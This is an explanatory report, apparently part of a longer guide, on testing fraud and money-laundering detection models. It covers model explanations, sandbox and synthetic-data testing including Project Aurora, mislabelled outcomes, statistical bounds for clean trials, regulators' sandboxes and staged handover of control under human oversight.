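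Only five of this study's 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and the researchers could not observe how people adapt over months of use. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, and Feedzai staff also took part in both earlier experiments. A vendor has little reason to invent disappointing results about a feature its customers ask for, but confirmation from an unconnected team would be better.

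Explanations do help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that all three kinds of explanation it examined reliably improved people's decisions in one task, spotting deception. It recommends testing people without explanations first, to see how much they could improve and what information they lack. If a fraud analyst has already noticed the new phone, a bar chart showing that the phone matters adds nothing, but it might help to tell the analyst that the same phone has appeared on six other accounts.

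None of these experiments covered money-laundering alerts, and their results may not carry over. Investigators have days for a case instead of a minute, and they have to write down what is suspicious, so an explanation could save them work even if it did not change their decision. Since a bank seldom learns who was guilty, it would have to judge the explanations by other measures, such as how long investigators take and how often a second reviewer, working without the model, agrees with their decisions.

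### What a bank can use explanations for

The best-supported use of explanations is finding faults in a model. LIME and SHAP exposed the planted causes that nobody had disguised, and the ranking in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* revealed a feature that contributed nothing. A validator can tolerate some errors because an explanation is only a lead. If SHAP suggests that a fraud model relies on the hour of the day, the validator can change the hour on a thousand payments and see whether the scores change, which takes an afternoon if the lead is false. However, failing to find a fault is poor evidence that none exists.

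Reason codes for refused borrowers need to meet a higher standard because applicants cannot check them. The lender should run the removal and repetition tests on refusals in particular, and repeat them after each retraining. It should focus on applicants close to the threshold, where a small error can change which reasons appear. If the top reasons keep changing without good cause, an interpretable model would be the safer choice.

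The evidence does not justify assuming that explanations improve fraud analysts' decisions. A bank that wants to show explanations to its analysts should first run its own trial, with the usual share of fraud, a group that sees no explanations, and losses measured in money. It should analyse the cases the model got wrong separately, because the analysts' job is to catch those errors.

An explanation cannot prove that a model is fair. A developer can deliberately disguise discrimination, and removing every feature that an explanation singles out may still leave a gap between groups. A lender has to measure approvals, errors and prices for each group on real applications, and compare the model with alternatives.

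## Testing the model in a sandbox

A bank can use a test sandbox, where the model's decisions affect nobody, to find many of the model's mistakes before they harm real customers. How much the bank learns depends on how closely the sandbox cases resemble those the model will handle in real use.

### Building the sandbox

The model must be able to act inside the sandbox without affecting anything outside it. The bank can give it a copy of the payment system with separate passwords and no connection to the live one, and replace each outside service with a dummy. When the model blocks a payment, the dummy records the block and returns the reply the real service would have given. One forgotten connection can do harm, for example if the test system still texts real customers.

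The simplest test is replay, in which the model scores past cases in the order they happened. The bank might train the model on payments from January to June and test it on July and August. The model may use only what the bank knew at the time of each payment. If a thief used a card on 3 July and the cardholder reported it on 20 July, the model has to score a payment on 10 July without using that report. Splitting the payments at random would make the test too easy, because the model could train on a thief's second payment with a stolen card and then be tested on the first.

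Criminals in old records do not react to a new model, so the bank also needs simulated adversaries that change tactics. Suppose the model blocks payments above £300 from a new phone. A simple adversary is a program that tries £900, halves the amount after each refusal and repeats whatever amount gets through. It fails at £900 and £450, then makes four payments of £225, so it still steals £900. In a replay of old records, the theft would have counted as stopped. The program should receive only the information a criminal would have, which is whether each payment went through, and not the model's score.

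A bank can also test the model by changing the simulated crime. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes stress tests with a simulator called AMLSim, in which the tester removes a planted laundering pattern or weakens one of its signs. If the model's score stays high after the tester removes the pattern, the model was relying on something else.

Stress scenarios change the conditions around the model. Kurshan and colleagues called the pandemic a natural stress test for financial AI, and a bank that kept its records from 2020 can replay them. It can also invent a crisis. If fraud in the card example rose tenfold and the model kept its recall and false positive rate, it would raise 13,950 alerts a month instead of 5,895. At ten minutes each, the analysts would need about 2,300 hours instead of 980. The model would pass this test even if the analysts could not keep up. *PixSim* (2026),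 a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant payment system, is useful here because it includes limits on how many cases analysts can handle.

The bank should also cut off, delay and corrupt each data feed in turn. For example, the service that recognises customers' phones might fail. If the software then fills the gap with "usual phone", the payment that scored 0.30 from a new phone scores 0.05 and goes through. If the software fills in "new phone" instead, the model may block thousands of honest customers. To pass, the system must detect that data are missing and switch to a fallback, such as a simple written rule or a human reviewer.

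The bank should fix the pass marks before it runs any of these tests, because a team that picks its measure afterwards can usually find one that its model passes. For the card model, the marks might look like this:

| Test | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|
| Replay of July and August | Recall of at least 90% with a false positive rate of at most 0.5% |
| Same replay, by customer group | No group's false positive rate above 0.7% |
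| Adversary that changes the amount | Average loss of less than £300 per stolen card |
| Phone feed fails | Fallback starts within one minute |
| Fraud rises tenfold | Analysts can still review every alert above an agreed score within a day |

It should also keep some cases back for a final test that each candidate takes once. Otherwise the developers will adjust the model after every failure until it suits those particular cases.

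### How synthetic transactions are made

Real transaction records contain few examples of any one crime and none of a crime that nobody has tried yet. They are also confidential, so they are hard to share with vendors or researchers. Synthetic data can help with both problems. A developer can produce it by simulating people who pay, earn and steal, or by training a model on real records to generate similar ones.

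PaySim takes the first approach. It simulates mobile money, a service that lets people pay by phone (Lopez-Rojas, Elmir and Axelsson, 2016, *Paysim*). Simulated customers deposit, transfer and withdraw money, and simulated thieves take over accounts and empty them. According to its accompanying notes, PaySim's developers first relied on predictions of how customers would use a service that had not yet launched, then rebuilt the simulator with totals from the service's real logs. *ECSEL* (2026) reports that the public dataset contains about 6.3 million transactions over 744 simulated hours, and that 8,213 of the transactions (0.13%) are fraudulent.

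*Anti-Money Laundering Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025) objects that PaySim's accounts make unrealistically few transactions, since an average account should make more than one a month. A fraud model that compares each payment with the customer's habits has almost no history to use in such data. PaySim's developers argued in *Analysis of fraud controls using the PaySim financial simulator* that simulated data could serve as well as the original data for setting fraud controls. But they were studying threshold controls, such as a limit on the size of a single transfer, which depend on realistic amounts rather than on the realistic histories that a model of behaviour needs.

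*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLworld, IBM's simulation of a whole economy. People and companies hold accounts at several banks, pay salaries, buy supplies and own shares in one another. Some of them also earn money from crime and launder it. The simulation covers nine kinds of crime, including smuggling and extortion. Criminals may send the money in a circle back to where it started, or scatter it across many accounts and gather it again in another. AMLworld includes eight such patterns, as well as laundering through ordinary business, such as when a crime boss pays employees.

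The simulator tracks every criminal dollar, so its labels are more complete than any bank's. If A pays B $100 of illicit money, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 of that to D, the simulator labels all three payments as laundering.

Altman and colleagues simulated worlds with more and less laundering. In each, they trained models on the earliest 60% of transactions, tuned them on the next 20% and tested them on the latest 20%. On the small datasets, XGBoost had an F1 score of 63% where laundering was more common and 27% where it was rarer. When they trained it in the world with more laundering and tested it in the one with less, it scored zero. On the medium-sized datasets, a model transferred this way scored 30%, slightly more than one trained in the world with less laundering from the start. Performance in one simulated world can therefore be a very poor guide to performance in another,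 even when the main difference is how often criminals launder money.

The Bank Account Fraud dataset comes from a trained generator instead of simulated people. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, started with real online applications to open accounts at a large bank, some of them from fraudsters using stolen or invented identities. They then:

1. chose 30 informative features;
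2. added random noise to the records and sorted ages and incomes into bands, to protect applicants' privacy;
3. trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network invents applications while another tries to tell them from real ones;
4. generated 2.5 million applications and kept a million that roughly matched the real volume and fraud rate in each of eight months;
5. made sure that no invented application exactly matched a real one.

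The third step failed for 20 of the 70 trained networks, which could not reproduce the month-to-month changes in volume and fraud.

This kind of generator copies relationships in the data but does not model a fraudster's goals, so it can't show how one would respond to being blocked. Jesus and colleagues approximated such a response by hand. In one version of their dataset, certain features help reveal fraud for the first six months and then stop, as if fraudsters had learned to avoid detection. Models trained on those six months did much worse in the last two months than models did in a version where the features stayed useful. The best models on the standard dataset were not always the best on versions that changed over time, so a bank that tests only under stable conditions may choose the wrong model.

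### Checking synthetic data against real data

*Exploring Synthetic Data Validation* (Marshall, Markham and colleagues, 2023) summarises a roundtable that the FCA held with Britain's data protection authority and the Alan Turing Institute, which approached validation through fidelity, utility and privacy. Fidelity means that the synthetic data have the same statistics as the real data, utility that they serve the same purpose, and privacy that they do not expose anyone in the original records.

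A validator can check fidelity one feature at a time by finding the largest gap between the feature's cumulative distributions in the real and synthetic data. For example, if 40% of real payments but 52% of synthetic ones are below £20, the gap at £20 is 0.12. For the Bank Account Fraud data, the largest gap averaged 0.125 across features. The validator should also compare the correlations between features in the two datasets.

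Developers without access to real records can compare their data with published statistics. *PixSim* uses its simulated transactions to recalculate every figure that Brazil's central bank publishes. Altman and colleagues found that AMLworld roughly matched US central bank statistics on the number of transactions per account and the mix of payment types. They also compared it with data from an Italian bank. Two laundering patterns made up one in about 21,000 transactions at the bank and one in 21,440 in the simulation.

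That match is weaker than it looks. Researchers found 855 instances of the patterns among the Italian bank's 180 million transactions, but reported only that each involved fewer than 20 accounts. The figure of one in 21,000 implies about ten transactions per instance; with five, it would be one in 42,000. The one-in-21,000 figure also leaves out any laundering the researchers missed. Altman and colleagues also acknowledge that small changes to the simulator's settings can greatly alter results such as the laundering rate.

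To check utility, a validator can train one model on real data and another on synthetic data, then test both on each. The table shows the recall that Jesus and colleagues found at a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Tested on real data | Tested on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real data | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Trained on synthetic data | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Training on synthetic data lowered recall on real applications by about 13 points. Testing on synthetic data was far more misleading. A model that would catch 754 of 1,000 real frauds appeared to catch only 372, so a bank with a pass mark of 70% would have rejected a good model. Some of this loss came from the noise added to protect privacy, which alone lowered recall by about five points. Jesus and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how closely a generator matched the real statistics and how well models performed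 on its data, so a validator can't treat a close match as evidence that the data is useful.

When a bank only wants to choose between a champion and a challenger model, their ranking matters more than their exact scores. The bank can score several older models on both kinds of data and check whether the rankings match.

Synthetic data can also make a test too easy. If simulated criminals always move larger sums than honest customers, a model can pass by using the amount alone. To prevent this, *Tide* (2026), another generator of laundering data, draws all transaction amounts from distributions fitted to public statistics. A validator can check for such flaws by training a model on each feature separately. The test is flawed if one feature is enough to catch most of the crime in the synthetic data but not in real records.

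The FCA's own project shows how hard these faults are to remove. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team took anonymised data from a bank, added laundering patterns designed by experts and used the combined data to generate a new dataset. Overall, the new dataset's statistics differed little from those of the source. Standard detection methods found some of the planted patterns easily and others with difficulty, as the team had hoped. But some customers had implausibly many accounts, and the generator created each transaction independently, although laundering depends on sequences of transactions. The team could not always tell whether a pattern came from the planted crimes, the privacy method or the interaction between them. If a firm mistakes an artefact for a sign of crime, it will train its model to find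 patterns that exist only in the dataset.

### Project Aurora

*Project Aurora* (2023) is the most prominent test of anti-money-laundering models on synthetic data. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which explores technology for central banks, ran the project. Criminals often move money through several banks and countries, while each bank sees only its own part. The project tested how much more laundering models could find with data on the whole network of transactions.

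The project team simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 financial institutions. It compared the account holders' behaviour with a private company's real data, and the overall totals with statistics from central banks and other public bodies. It then added two kinds of money laundering: complex layering, in which money passes through successive layers of accounts, and smurfing, in which criminals split money into sums too small to trigger a report.

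The test compared how well four learned models and a set of fixed rules found the launderers, using data first from single institutions, then from one country, and finally from all six countries. Within single institutions, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and the learned models found more than twice as many. The best model, a graph neural network, learns from the links between accounts and found about 80% with data from all six countries. Within single institutions, most of the models trained on labelled examples produced about 40% fewer false positives than the rules. With national data, they produced about 75% fewer than the rules had within single institutions.

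Sharing such data would raise privacy problems, so the team repeated the test with protected data. It had planned to encrypt everything in a way that still allowed calculations, but the encrypted data were too large to process, so it encrypted only the information that identified people and added noise to the rest. A system that pooled these data across borders found about 75% of launderers, with 80% fewer false positives than the rules in single institutions. When institutions kept their data and shared only what their models had learned, they found slightly under 70% of launderers, and false positives fell by only 40%.

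BIS's *Project Aurora* web page reports up to three times as much money laundering detected, with up to 80% fewer false positives. The project's 2023 report cites an estimate that 90–95% of laundering alerts today are false positives. If 5 of every 100 alerts are correct now, these gains would, at most, change that to 15 correct alerts and 19 false ones. That would transform an investigator's work, but the gains come from both a better kind of model and a much wider view of the data, so a bank that buys only the model would get only part of them.

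The simulation also made the task easier for the models. They trained on the same two kinds of laundering they later had to find, and no scheme lasted longer than 14 days. Every institution recorded its data in the same way with nothing missing, and the criminals never changed their methods. The project team wrote the rules used as the benchmark, and *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that the team did not disclose how it generated the data, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the comparison was fair. However, the team did not tune the models for the task, and careful tuning might have improved them.

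Aurora is good evidence for the already plausible idea that a view across institutions helps to find networks that span them. It does not establish how many real launderers a bank would catch. BIS calls for pilots with real data that run alongside banks' existing systems, and the project's second phase is meant to include real-world trials. BIS's *Project Hertha* applied the same idea to data from a payment system, and measured what the wider view added to a modelled benchmark of banks working alone.

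### What a blocked payment hides

Real payment records lack some outcomes that a simulation can supply. When a bank lets a payment through, it eventually learns whether the cardholder disputes it. If the bank blocks the payment, there is nothing to dispute, so it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this as a problem of selective labels, in which the model's decisions determine which outcomes the bank sees.

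The problem can invalidate a comparison between champion and challenger. In the card example, the champion flags 900 frauds and 4,995 honest payments and misses 100 frauds. Suppose the bank blocks everything the champion flags and records every blocked payment as fraud. Its records for the month then show 5,995 frauds instead of 1,000. Now suppose a challenger catches more fraud and wrongly flags fewer honest payments. It catches 880 of the 900 frauds that the champion flagged and 70 of the 100 that the champion missed. It wrongly flags 2,500 honest payments, 2,000 of which the bank had blocked.

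| Model and source of labels | Frauds caught | Recall | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion, true labels | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 4,995 | 15% |
| Challenger, true labels | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 2,500 | 28% |
| Champion, bank's records | 5,895 of 5,995 | 98% | 0 | 100% |
| Challenger, bank's records | 2,950 of 5,995 | 49% | 500 | 86% |

According to the bank's records, the champion never makes a false alert, because its own decisions created the labels. The challenger seems to miss half of all fraud, mostly because it would have let honest customers pay. If the bank retrains its model on these records, the model learns to repeat the old mistakes.

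Leaving out the blocked payments creates the opposite bias. The only frauds left in the records are the 100 that the champion missed, so the champion's recall is necessarily zero, while the challenger catches 70 of them.

In money-laundering work, reliable labels are lacking mainly for cases that the old system never flagged, because nobody investigates them. The simulator in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) reproduces this problem by labelling a transaction as criminal only if simulated rules flag it and a simulated investigator agrees. It labels all other crime as legitimate. The simulator also keeps a record of which transactions were actually criminal, so developers can measure how much the false labels skew a model.

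In *Argo-Bench* (2026), an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers at a simulated delivery company who stole orders. It treated the old risk engine's decisions and confirmed theft cases as the truth, and its model achieved an AUC of 0.932 against these labels. But of 659 couriers whom the engine had warned in the first half of the year, 453 were thieves, and the engine had never deactivated 254 of them. The result mainly shows that a model can score well against bad labels. It shows less about the agent's judgement, because the agent's instructions had recommended these labels.

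The most reliable remedy is to let through a small random share of blocked payments and check which are fraudulent. Releasing 1% of the 5,895 payments flagged each month would let through about 59, including nine frauds. At an invented average of £200 per fraud, this would cost £1,800 a month. But a sample of 59 payments would only narrow the champion's precision to between about 8% and 27%. A year of releases would narrow it to between 13% and 18%, at a cost of about £22,000. The bank would also be testing on live customers, which requires care, and would have to refund the victims.

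*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest scores may never learn which claims are fraudulent. The insurer can instead choose claims at random, giving those that look more suspicious a higher chance of selection. It then catches somewhat less fraud in the short run but gets better labels.

Asking the customer for proof costs less than releasing payments unchecked. In *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021), a large app challenged 12,474 suspicious payments over three months with a check that verifies the customer's card. The check passed 7,612 of them, and only 12 of these led to a chargeback, in which the bank reverses a disputed payment. Blocking all the suspicious payments would have turned away thousands that nobody disputed. But some victims may not have reported a theft, and the results don't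 show how many of the 4,862 payments that failed the check were honest.

Banks can also infer the missing labels. Lenders call this reject inference, and use the repayment records of accepted applicants to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites research that found the assumption behind this method holds only under narrow conditions. It also describes a method that uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a strict analyst and a lenient one receive similar alerts, the payments that only the lenient one releases give some idea of what the strict one blocks. This costs nothing extra, but it works only if the bank does not give either analyst harder cases.

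Inferred labels may be good enough for broad decisions, such as which kind of payment to release. *SR-Fraud* (2026) compared inferred and true labels in a replay of payment fraud, using a system that selects blocked payments to release. The system improved recall over a fixed model by 12.3 percentage points when using inferred labels and by 15.0 when using true ones, and it selected the same general kind of payment in both cases. An inferred label could still be wrong for a particular payment.

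### How many clean trials are enough

Some failures are so serious that the bank wants to see none at all during testing, such as the model freezing the account of a customer who has done nothing wrong. But even a long run without failures leaves some doubt. If the model fails in a share p of cases, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which this probability is 5%:

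(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the model completes n sandbox trials without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
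| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. If it applied to every payment, the bank in the card example would have 100 such failures a month. The test can also reject a good model, because one that fails in only 1 in 100,000 cases has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The bank can allow one failure, but it then needs about 47,000 trials to reach the same bound, and it must choose this option before testing starts.

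The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and sandbox trials seldom are. Suppose the bank creates 30,000 cases by making 100 slight variations of each of 300 scenarios. If the model handles all variations of a scenario alike, the bank has effectively run 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. Partial dependence also weakens the bound considerably. To estimate the equivalent number of independent trials, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 cases per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 900.

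No formula can correct for unrealistic trials, because the bound applies only to the mix of cases in the sandbox. If the sandbox lacks a kind of payment that makes up one in 1,000 live payments, and the model always fails on that kind, the true failure rate is at least ten times the supposed limit, however many sandbox trials the model has passed.

The bound also applies to only one version of the model. After retraining, the old trials no longer count in full, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. It would also be misleading to test many versions and report only the result of one that passed. If a bank tests 20 independently trained versions that each fail in 1 of 10,000 cases, the chance that at least one gets through 30,000 trials without a failure is 64%.

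### What authorities offer

Building a sandbox requires computing power and data that a small firm may not have, and several authorities now provide them. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* gives selected firms a secure cloud environment with powerful processors, AI tools, synthetic datasets and expert advice. It is mainly a test sandbox, although an authority runs it. NVIDIA and the data platform NayaOne support it. The first group had 22 firms chosen from 132 applicants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The second has 21 organisations chosen from 199 applications and runs until the end of December 2026. Anthropic gave them access to Claude. Their projects include detecting fraud and making payments by AI agents safer.

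The FCA says that taking part does not mean it approves or endorses a product, so participation carries less weight than the exit report from an AI Act sandbox.

The FCA has published more about the programme than about how well the models performed. In FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase (January 2026) video Transcript* (2026), participants praise the chance to experiment early and meet the regulator, but this is not evidence about their products. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, describes good and poor practice, drawing partly on the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing. The regulator also made the synthetic money-laundering data available for a joint exercise in which firms could demonstrate their detection tools.

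The Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened a sandbox for generative AI in August 2024, together with the technology park Cyberport. That December, it announced the first group of 15 projects from ten banks, covering risk management, fraud prevention and customer service. The authority offers supervisory feedback and computing power, and has shared practical lessons from the trials with other banks. Because it chooses projects from banks it already supervises, they are closer to real use than a start-up's prototype. However, outsiders cannot learn from such lessons how often a given model failed.

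### Do sandboxes make products safer?

The evidence on sandboxes run by authorities mostly concerns business success. The best-known study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a 2020 BIS working paper by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, found that firms that entered the FCA's sandbox raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not, and that their chance of raising any rose by half. Investors may have valued the closer contact with the regulator. But a firm can raise money for a product that harms its customers, and the study did not measure such harm.

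The FCA's early figures have the same limitation. About 90% of the firms in the first group moved towards a wider launch after testing, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. This could mean that the sandbox helped firms correct their products, that the FCA picked good firms, or that the tests were easy to pass. FCA's *Theme 4* reports that applications to the regulatory sandbox rose from 52 to 142 in a year, but demand is not evidence of safety either.

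Many firms in sandboxes have also struggled to find real customers willing to take part in tests, according to research reported by FF News. A firm that can recruit only a few dozen is unlikely to discover a failure that affects one customer in 1,000. To find out whether sandboxes improve safety, an authority would have to compare complaints, losses and serious incidents at firms that took part with those at similar firms that applied and narrowly missed a place.

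Critics object that test sandboxes cannot reproduce live conditions, where criminals invent methods that no simulator contains and customers complain, give up or move to another bank. Gosland and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that their data can contain only known forms of money laundering, and that firms may become good at finding the planted patterns without getting better at finding others, in which case a good result could give false confidence.

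Failing a sandbox test can be informative even when passing it is not. A model that blocks thousands of honest customers when its phone data disappear will probably do the same after launch, and it is much better to discover this beforehand. The bank can also create conditions in a sandbox that it could never responsibly create for real customers, such as a tenfold rise in fraud during a data failure. However, an unrealistic test can also fail a good model, as the 37.2% recall on the synthetic account applications shows. The bank should therefore find out why a model failed before rejecting it, and should not let a model act on customers based on sandbox results alone.

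## Handing over control in stages

A model that has passed its sandbox tests may still make mistakes with live customers and criminals. A bank can limit the damage by giving the model authority gradually and withdrawing it if the results are poor. No rule discussed so far prescribes the stages. The table sets out an invented scheme for the bank in the card example, which wants to replace its working champion model with a challenger.

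| Stage | Entry test | Evidence gathered | Trigger for going back | Who approves entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the model scores every payment and nothing acts on the scores | Sandbox pass marks met | Recall and false alerts beside the champion's; speed; missing data | Recall 2 points below the champion's after a month | Model owner and validator |
| Human approval: an analyst accepts or rejects each proposed action | Better than the champion on the same payments | How often analysts overrule the model, and how often they are right | Analysts miss over 30% of planted errors, or fall a day behind | Head of fraud, with the validator's consent |
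| Small live share: the model acts alone on 5% of cards | Analysts' corrections show no serious fault | Complaints, repeat attempts, losses | 20 or more alerts in a day, about twice the normal number | Head of fraud, with the validator's consent |
| Action under human watch: the model acts on all cards while staff monitor it and can stop it | Three months on the live share without a serious incident | Daily alert counts, errors by customer group, stop drills | False positive rate above 0.7%, or a failed drill | Risk committee |
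| Wider authority: the model takes further kinds of action, with lighter monitoring | Six months under watch, and a separate case for each new action | Random audits, comparison with a holdout group | No measurable benefit over the holdout, or a change outside the approved plan | Risk committee and a named senior manager |

The bank should fix its own thresholds before each stage begins, for the same reason that it fixes its sandbox pass marks in advance. It should also make demotion easier than promotion. Promotion needs the validator's consent here, but the fraud manager on duty should be able to demote the model at any hour without anyone else's approval. Demotion only works if the champion is still running and ready to take over, so the bank has to maintain two models for a while.

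Human approval must be adapted for card payments, because there is no time to consult an analyst while the customer waits at the till. The champion can keep deciding on payments, and an analyst can approve the challenger's proposed follow-up actions, such as blocking the card.

### What shadow running can measure

In shadow running, the bank sends the new model (the challenger) a copy of each live payment and stores its score with the model version, the inputs and the time taken. The current model (the champion) still makes the decision. This tests the challenger on the real data feeds, including their gaps and delays, without affecting anyone.

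The bank also gets useful labels. If only the challenger flags a payment, the payment goes through and the bank finds out whether the cardholder disputes it. When the champion blocks a payment, there is no charge to dispute, so the bank has to find out whether it was fraud in some other way, for example by asking the customer.

Because both models score the same payments, the bank can make a paired comparison. Take the challenger from the sandbox section, which catches 95% of fraud against the champion's 90%. Of the month's 1,000 frauds, both models catch 880 and both miss 30. The champion alone catches 20 and the challenger alone catches 70. Only those last 90 frauds distinguish the models. With b and c for the two numbers and n for all frauds, the standard error of the difference in recall (roughly, the typical size of the error due to chance) is

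√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

which comes to 0.9 percentage points, for a difference of 5. If the bank instead gave each model a random half of the payments, each would meet 500 frauds and the standard error would be 1.7 points. The split trial would need about three times as many frauds to be equally precise, since one model might get the easier cases by luck.

Shadow running can still overstate a model's performance. Suppose a thief makes five payments with a stolen card and the challenger flags all of them, so the shadow record shows five frauds caught. In live use, the thief might have responded to the first refusal by switching to another card or making five smaller payments that the model would have missed. Counting stolen cards instead of payments removes some of the exaggeration, but testers can observe how people respond to the model only once its decisions take effect.

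### How long a live trial takes

A 5% share of the card traffic is 50,000 payments a month, of which about 50 are fraudulent. If the model's true recall is r and it meets n frauds, the standard error of the measured recall is

√(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

With r at 0.9 and n at 50, the standard error is about 4.2 points, so a month's trial of a model with 90% recall could easily produce a figure anywhere between 82% and 98%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 frauds, or 18 months. Fraud tactics can change within days, so by then the bank would be averaging recall over several kinds of fraud and probably several versions of the model.

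| Share of cards | Frauds a month | Standard error after one month | Time to reach 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 4.2 points | 18 months |
| 10% | 100 | 3.0 points | 9 months |
| 25% | 250 | 1.9 points | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 500 | 1.3 points | 1.8 months |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.9 months |

A larger share gives faster answers but exposes more people to a fault. If a software error made the model flag 5% of honest payments, a day at the 5% share would affect about 83 honest payments, and a day at the 50% share about 830. A bank could start at 1% for a few days to find gross errors, then go to 5%, and increase the share again once the alert counts look normal.

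In practice the figures are somewhat worse than in the table. The bank should assign whole cards to the trial, because otherwise a thief refused by one model could try again and get the other. But frauds on the same card tend to resemble each other. If each stolen card produces three frauds, and the correlation between their results is 0.5, then 50 frauds provide only as much information as 25 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 6 points. Disputes also arrive weeks late.

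False alerts are much easier to measure. The 5% share contains 49,950 honest payments a month, so the bank can estimate a false positive rate of 0.5% with a standard error of only 0.03 percentage points, provided it finds out which blocked payments were honest. A rise to 0.7% would be obvious. The bank can also notice a sudden fault without labels by counting alerts. It expects about ten a day. An alarm set at 20 alerts a day would go off by chance about once a year, and within about three days on average if the false positive rate doubled.

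A small live share therefore measures recall poorly. Shadow running measures it better, because a single month covers all 1,000 frauds. The bank uses the live share to find out what happens when the model acts: whether honest customers try again or give up, whether the call centre can cope, and whether thieves adapt.

Once the challenger handles most cards, the bank can leave a random 5% with the champion as a holdout group and compare losses and complaints between the two groups. Since the champion catches 90% of fraud and the challenger 95%, the bank would miss two or three more frauds a month, losing about £500 at £200 each. Customers in the holdout bear part of that loss, so the holdout should have an end date. Thieves may also move from the better-protected cards to the holdout cards, which would make the challenger look better than it is. The bank would then see attempted fraud on the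 holdout cards rise after launch.

### Whether reviewers catch the model's errors

Human approval only protects customers if the analysts notice when the model is wrong. The experiment with three fraud analysts at an online retailer gives some reason to doubt they will, because those analysts did worse when they saw the model's score. With the score, they caught 25.0% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 19.6% of honest payments.

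Suppose the bank's analysts did no better on the challenger's proposals, and that the challenger raised the same alerts as the original card model. They would confirm 225 of the 900 frauds it had caught and 979 of its 4,995 false alerts. Recall would fall from 90% for the model alone to 22.5% with human approval. The bank would miss 675 more frauds, while 4,016 fewer honest customers would have trouble with their cards, about six for each additional missed fraud. This calculation is pessimistic because the retailer's payments were ones the model was unsure about, and real alerts include many easier cases. But it shows that adding a person can make the system worse at its main task.

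The best measurements of deference come from medicine. In a 2023 study of automation bias in mammography, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they made mistakes in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions, whether or not they followed the suggestion. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so part of the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may be due to harder images.

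Alert fatigue can produce the opposite error, in which people dismiss a warning because most earlier ones were false. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, so the range does not measure mistakes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured mistakes more directly in a laboratory experiment published in 2005. Volunteers doing a simplified version of baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

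The error analysts are likely to make depends on the model's precision. In the card example, 85% of alerts are false, so analysts get used to rejecting them and may reject one that flags real fraud. If a later model had a precision of 95%, they would get used to accepting alerts and be more likely to accept the rare one that flags an honest customer. A heavy workload makes both errors more likely, since a team with half the hours it needs has five minutes for each alert instead of ten.

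None of these studies covered months of routine work by bank staff, so a bank should measure its own reviewers. It can mix 100 planted cases a month into the queue, some with a wrong recommendation, and record how many the analysts get right. If they get 80 right, the standard error is 4 percentage points, small enough to notice a serious decline. The bank can also have analysts record a first opinion before they see the score. That takes longer, but the bank then learns how often they change their minds after seeing the score and whether their decisions improve.

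A human on the loop watches alert counts, failed data feeds and complaints, because the bank handles about 23 payments a minute, too many to watch individually. This person must also be able to switch the model off. The bank should therefore test how quickly staff respond to a staged fault and how long the champion takes to resume control.

### How far each action may go

A bank can estimate whether human approval is worth having for a particular action. Let q be the model's precision, F the harm from a wrong action, L the loss from a fraud that gets through and t the cost of one review. Reviewers stop a share c of the wrong actions, and mistakenly stop a share m of the right ones. Approval pays if

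(1 − q) × c × F > q × m × L + t

This example assumes a precision of 15.3%, an invented loss of £200 per fraud and £5 for ten minutes of an analyst's time. If reviewers performed like the analysts who saw the retailer's score, they would stop 80% of wrong actions (c = 0.80) and 75% of right ones (m = 0.75). Approval would then be worthwhile only for actions that do more than about £41 of harm when they are wrong. If reviewers instead stopped 90% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones, the threshold would fall to about £11. Wrongly refusing a coffee purchase does less harm than either threshold, while freezing an account and making someone miss the rent does far more.

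An average cannot capture harm that money does not repair, which is why reversibility should set a ceiling regardless of the sum. The OCC's risk tiers also take it into account. For the invented bank, the ceilings might be as follows:

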